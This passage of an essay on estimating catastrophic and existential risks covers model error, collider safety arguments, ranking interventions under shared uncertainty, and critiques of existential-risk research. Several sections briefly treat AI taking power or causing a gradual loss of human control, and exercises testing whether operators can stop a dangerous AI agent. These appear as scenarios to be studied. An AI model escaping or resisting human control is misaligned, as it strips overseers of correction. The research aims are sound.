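| What lowering the risk is worth | Not attempted | Biosecurity against other spending; faster science against slower | Recalculation with other risk estimates and other views of later centuries |

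In the last column, only the asteroid discoveries and the accident at Three Mile Island check a model against events. The other checks compare a model with another model or with other people's opinions, which may share its mistakes. Five questions can help a reader judge whether a new model supports an estimate, a ranking or neither.

### Did new evidence enter?

Someone who has never calculated what her beliefs imply can correct her estimate by working through a model. After that, she should narrow her range only if she learns something new. Astronomers did so each time they found an asteroid and calculated its orbit. Bates added people's opinions but no new facts about AI, and the same 42 sets of answers gave totals from 1.6% to 18.7%, depending on how he combined and averaged them.

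Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources in this field and found that 45% relied at least partly on somebody's judgement, without direct reference to data, models or analytical arguments. These included every source that discussed AI. An expert's judgement may draw on a lot of evidence, but debating it doesn't necessarily add any. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that few participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. In the later study, some concerned participants lowered their estimates because of government and public reactions, which were new evidence from outside the debate.

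Near misses are another source of evidence. Beard and colleagues describe asteroids of a certain size that hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of a century without a hit is 67%, so an analyst with 100 years of records would probably see none and underestimate the risk. She could correct her estimate by counting the asteroids of the same size that passed close by. If ten came close for every one that hit, she should expect to see about four near misses in the century.

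This works for asteroids because anyone can measure how far away one passed. Until experts agree on a way to judge how close a nuclear incident came to war, adding incidents to Baum and his co-authors' list of 60 will do little to narrow the estimate.

### A limit on how far calculation can lower a small risk

Good evidence can narrow a risk only as far as the argument built on it is reliable. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the overall probability as

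P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If a better calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the reader's answer would still be about one in a million.

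A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction.

They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

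The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth, the Moon or visible stars. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. By then the collider had run for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion a year, but it depended on a new argument that could also be wrong.

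Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this kind of reasoning that a forecaster who allows for model error ends up with a guess, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong or what the risk would be if it were. Ord and colleagues agree that these two quantities are very hard to estimate, but argue that even crude values show when a published figure is too low. The formula is therefore more useful for detecting false precision in an estimate than for producing a precise new one.

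A second argument can help if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, both would be flawed one time in a million. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider uses three arguments this way. Known physics implies tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and natural ones would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If they lost their charge too, the survival of dense stars shows they would grow too slowly to matter.

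The problem hardly affects larger risks. If there is a 10% chance that Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk is flawed, the total would be 4.5% if the risk were then zero, and 6.5% if it were 20%. The asteroid result also holds. With the known asteroids ruled out, the risk of a large impact is about 1 in 90,000 a century. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the orbit calculations are worthless and the old risk of 1 in 5,000 still applies, the 1 in 90,000 risk rises by only about 2%.

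### Do the uncertain factors cancel?

A comparison can be more reliable than either of the totals it compares, because an error that affects both options equally leaves their order unchanged. This helps more when the options share more of their uncertainty.

Suppose option A seems to avert three times as much risk as option B. (The figures are invented, and the uncertainties are lognormal.) The two options share every source of uncertainty except one, which leaves their ratio uncertain by a factor of 4 either way, as a 90% range. The middle 90% of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so on the logarithmic scale

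standard deviation of the ratio = ln 4 / 1.645 = 0.84

A's threefold lead is ln 3, or 1.10, which is 1.3 standard deviations. About 90% of the area under a bell curve lies above a point 1.3 standard deviations below its centre, so A has the larger benefit in about 90% of random draws. This would be true even if the total risk were uncertain by a factor of a thousand, because the total multiplies both benefits.

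Now suppose the options share nothing, and each benefit is uncertain by its own factor of 10 either way. Each has a standard deviation of ln 10 / 1.645, or 1.40, and the two combine:

√(1.40² + 1.40²) = 1.98

The same lead is now only 0.55 standard deviations, so A ranks first in about 71% of draws. Adding competitors makes its first place even less certain.

| What is uncertain | Draws in which A comes first |
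|---|---|
| Only the ratio, by a factor of 4 either way | 90% |
| Each benefit by a factor of 10, with four-fifths of the variance shared | 89% |
| Each benefit by its own factor of 10 | 71% |
| The same, with two options like B | 57% |
| The same, with eight options like B | 29% |

In the last row, A is still more likely to be best than any single competitor, but it usually isn't best. An analyst should therefore trust a ranking of two similar measures much more than a ranking of many unrelated ones.

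The two teams that assessed laboratory influenza produced risk estimates that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. This difference doesn't affect the proportional benefit of an intervention, because both teams modelled the risk as a chain of two events, a laboratory infection and a failure of biosecurity. Halving the chance of either event would halve both estimates.

SaferAI's models support some uses but not others. Errors in the number of attackers and the damage per attack cancel when a company compares two steps of the same attack. But when a government divides money among the nine scenarios, those errors cancel only if they are similar in every scenario.

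In estimates of asteroid damage, separate uncertainties did change the ranking. Specialists used the same impact rates for tsunamis and climate effects but needed a different damage model for each. A new wave model then moved tsunamis from first place to far behind climate effects.

### Does the order survive other numbers and another structure?

The percentages in the table assume that the model is right about how each option works. A reader should first check whether the analysts changed the model's inputs, one at a time and then together, and counted how often the ranking of the options stayed the same. The reader should then check whether they rebuilt the model in another credible way and repeated the test.

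Rebuilding can matter more. Suppose A wins 90% of draws in the model an analyst prefers, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that a different structure is correct, in which B is three times as good as A with the same uncertainty. A then wins in

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of cases. She could run the preferred model 10,000 times without any sign of this, because every draw would assume the same structure.

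Counting how often each option is better also ignores how much better it is. Suppose the preferred structure holds four times out of five, and in it A averts 3 units of risk and B averts 1. In the other structure, A averts 1 and B averts 30. A is usually the better option, but B averts 6.8 units on average and A averts 2.6.

The nuclear war model passes part of this test. Moving submarines away ranked above lowering alerts in both versions of the model, but only assuming countries would lower alerts half the time. The model also leaves out deliberate attacks, which could change the ranking.

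Barrett's invented comparison fails the test, as he intended. Asteroid tracking ranked above a food stockpile until he added nuclear war, which raised the value of only the stockpile and put it first. Muñoz Morán's model of the future allows a similar check on how long a measure's effect lasts. A policy that halves the risk for five years can beat one that cuts it by a quarter for five years, but lose to it if the weaker policy's effect lasts 50 years.

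Bates checked his survey in several ways, but he mostly looked at how the total changed. His ranking of research questions is therefore a suggestion to investigate, and is too uncertain to determine how a funder should divide a budget.

Beard and colleagues cite a proof that every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network, the kind of diagram SaferAI uses. This gives analysts a standard way to try another structure: convert the tree, then add arrows for causes that several events share, such as the power supply in the invented reactor. The analyst must then supply a probability for every combination of causes, and when data are scarce, her starting assumptions can strongly affect the result.

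In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that most research on existential risk is structured wrongly. They say these researchers take one hazard at a time, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus, and ask whether it could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster specialists also study how exposed and vulnerable people are and what risks a response creates.

One example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. This might not threaten humanity by itself. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for years, the warming that the spraying had masked would arrive quickly, on top of the war. A model with separate branches for war and climate would leave out this combination. It could also undervalue measures that help after any disaster, such as food reserves.

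Their criticism applies more to Carlsmith's chain and SaferAI's cyber models, which each cover a single kind of hazard. It applies less to Cotton-Barratt's chain, which includes response and resilience, and to Barrett's model, which includes a stockpile that helps after two different disasters. A more complex model would need more numbers that nobody knows, so extra links are worth adding mainly when they could change the ranking of the options.

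### Would any credible value change a decision?

If an action is best across the whole credible range, a narrower estimate won't improve the choice. Baum made this point in his reply to Beard and colleagues. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he adds that people often make important decisions about these risks without any numbers.

At $50,000 per life-year, the three models of biological risk agree about the biosecurity programme under one assumption about later centuries and disagree under the other. In Clancy's analysis of science, the choice of forecasters can change the answer only when he includes extinction.

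The same test applies to choosing research. In the example of A and B, a funder who had to choose now should pick A in both versions, because its expected benefit is three times as large. The value of information is how much her expected benefit would rise if she could first learn exactly how good each option was. The rise is about 2% when only the ratio is uncertain and about 16% when each option is separately uncertain by a factor of 10. This assumes that the two options contribute equally to the uncertainty in the ratio.

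Sometimes the number that could change a decision is one that nobody has published. Ord and colleagues consider whether it was right to switch on the Large Hadron Collider. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths as the price of the research. Then the part of the risk that comes from a flawed safety argument must satisfy

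P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015

If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, which they consider generous, the chance of disaster if it is wrong must be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. An independent check of the argument could therefore contribute a lot to this decision, while lowering the official estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would contribute almost nothing.

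An obvious objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, which makes *not* dropping it just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. That answer is reasonable for pencils, but it doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism has to be before the possibility of a flawed argument should affect a decision. The figure for P(X | not A) depends on the same judgement.

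### Could events show the model wrong?

A model of a disaster that has never happened can still make predictions about smaller or earlier events. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model that covers disasters of every size gives the right frequency for the common ones. Scientists can check asteroid models this way, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor accept the estimate of asteroid risk but reject those for AI.

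Security firms could also check SaferAI's prediction about ransomware attacks. Bates's result, that about half of the possible worlds have a risk below 3%, is much harder to test. It describes how his spreadsheet combined answers, so no event short of a catastrophe would contradict it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, want researchers to replace the question of how likely AI is to cause extinction with narrower, testable ones. They suggest measuring the chances that people will detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, that they can stop it once they detect it, and that essential services will survive or recover from a specified disruption.

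A few trials could be informative here. Suppose a model assumes that operators will stop a dangerous AI agent 90% of the time once they have noticed it. If they stopped it in only 10 of 20 realistic exercises, the assumption would almost certainly be wrong, since a 90% success rate would produce a result that bad less than once in 100,000 sets of exercises. The model's builders could then correct that step, even though the total risk would still be unknown.

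Sienicki and Sienicki count detection as timely only if people can still respond, so a study must record late warnings as failures. It should also count false alarms. They caution that results for today's systems may not hold for more capable ones. Recovery from a local power failure doesn't show how likely recovery from a global collapse is, and a society that hasn't recovered after ten years may still be able to.

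When events are too slow or too rare to test a model's predictions, people can look for mistakes in the model directly. Ord and colleagues recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations independently, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another plays devil's advocate and argues that the danger is real. Agreement between the teams supports the model less strongly than a correct prediction would.

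### The dispute over simple methods

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of quantifying existential risk, on a scale from very low to high. The table gives seven of them. Its last column shows which of the eight cases is closest to each method, though the matches are rough.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low | Engineered pandemics |
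| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Reactors and nuclear war |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium | SaferAI |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High | Asteroids |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low | Carlsmith |
| Surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Bates |
| Structured questioning of experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Forecasters who disagree |

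They think simple models will be of limited use in estimating existential risk. The models can still suggest research and give others a starting estimate to revise, but they are dangerous because they are most persuasive when their users are overconfident.

The ratings are less informative about ranking, because "usefulness" combines a method's credibility, the quality of its numbers and the insight it gives into managing the risk. A chain model may do badly on the first two and well on the third. Sandberg and Nelson's chain gives no total, but it shows why the hardest step deserves the most attention. Beard and colleagues rate fault trees higher partly for this kind of insight, because the diagrams reveal ways to prevent an accident.

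Baum notes that the methods with better scores for rigour, uncertainty and usefulness were harder to use. He concludes that good analysis takes more work, that quick calculations often have flaws that are easy to overlook, and that analysts should sometimes not calculate a probability. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept this trade-off but reply that researchers could easily improve both the quality of the methods and their ease of use.

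Beard and colleagues' original article supports the reply with examples. Many analysts could have set out their reasoning and uncertainty with little extra effort but did not, and Beard and colleagues suspect that these analysts were protecting their reputations. An hour of training in probability noticeably improves people's forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports separately how likely an outcome is and how confident its authors are in the finding. A risk analyst could do the same with almost no extra work.

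Cremer and Kemp's objection is harder to answer with better technique. They argue that numbers can make personal intuitions and unusual moral views look objective. Many definitions of existential catastrophe refer to the loss of humanity's "potential" or of "expected value", and people disagree about what these mean. Under some definitions, a peaceful world that stopped developing technology would count as an existential catastrophe, just as nuclear war would. Journalists also report Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, although he means something much broader.

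Carlsmith's last premise shows how much a moral judgement can change a model's estimate. He gives 95% to the claim that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gives 40%. Using 40% and keeping his other five probabilities lowers his total from 5.1% to 2.2%, without changing any prediction about what AI will do.

This factor cancels when a funder compares two ways of preventing AI from taking power, because it multiplies the benefit of both. It doesn't cancel when she compares either of them with an asteroid search, since nearly everyone would regard extinction by an asteroid as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp's objection is therefore strongest against totals and rankings of different hazards. They also object that researchers rank speculative hazards such as AI above climate change, for which there is far more data. The risk estimates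 for AI and climate change share few uncertainties, so ranking the two hazards is much less secure than ranking measures against one of them.

They also believe that many researchers treat new technology as inevitable and so neglect the option of stopping it. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. A model's structure can build in this kind of assumption, because nobody can use the model to rank an option it leaves out. A ban on AI research is a separate item in Cappelen and colleagues' list of ways to survive, but Carlsmith's chain has no separate step for it.

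Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the study of which futures are good, and letting the public help decide which risks to accept. They accept that risk analysis will always involve some values, and ask for precise definitions and openly stated assumptions. Moral assumptions are as easy to hide in prose as in numbers. A chain model with a separate moral step comes closer to what they ask for than a single figure does, because a reader who disagrees with that step can replace it and recalculate.

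Sienicki and Sienicki try to work without a precise total probability. They would compare the pathways that two analysts have in mind before comparing the analysts' final probabilities, identify the assumptions each pathway requires, and look for observations that would strengthen or weaken those assumptions. They also ask which safeguards would work under many different conditions. This is close to using a model for ranking, but they give no probabilities and don't rank the assumptions.

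They do show why a ranking can't rely on one intermediate measure. They split the risk from AI as

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where E is an existential outcome, C a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and Q the chance of avoiding E if C happens. The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control with no sudden disaster. In an invented example that leaves this term out, a safeguard prevents most of the milder catastrophes and none of the worst.

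| | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a milder catastrophe, 1% of which end in E | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of a severe catastrophe, 50% of which end in E | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of avoiding E after a catastrophe (Q) | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Existential risk | 0.59% | 0.51% |

The safeguard lowers the total risk but makes Q look much worse, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes are severe. An analyst who ranked measures by their effect on Q would reject it. To avoid this mistake, she needs a rough estimate of the relative probability of the two kinds of catastrophe. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor would not change the verdict.
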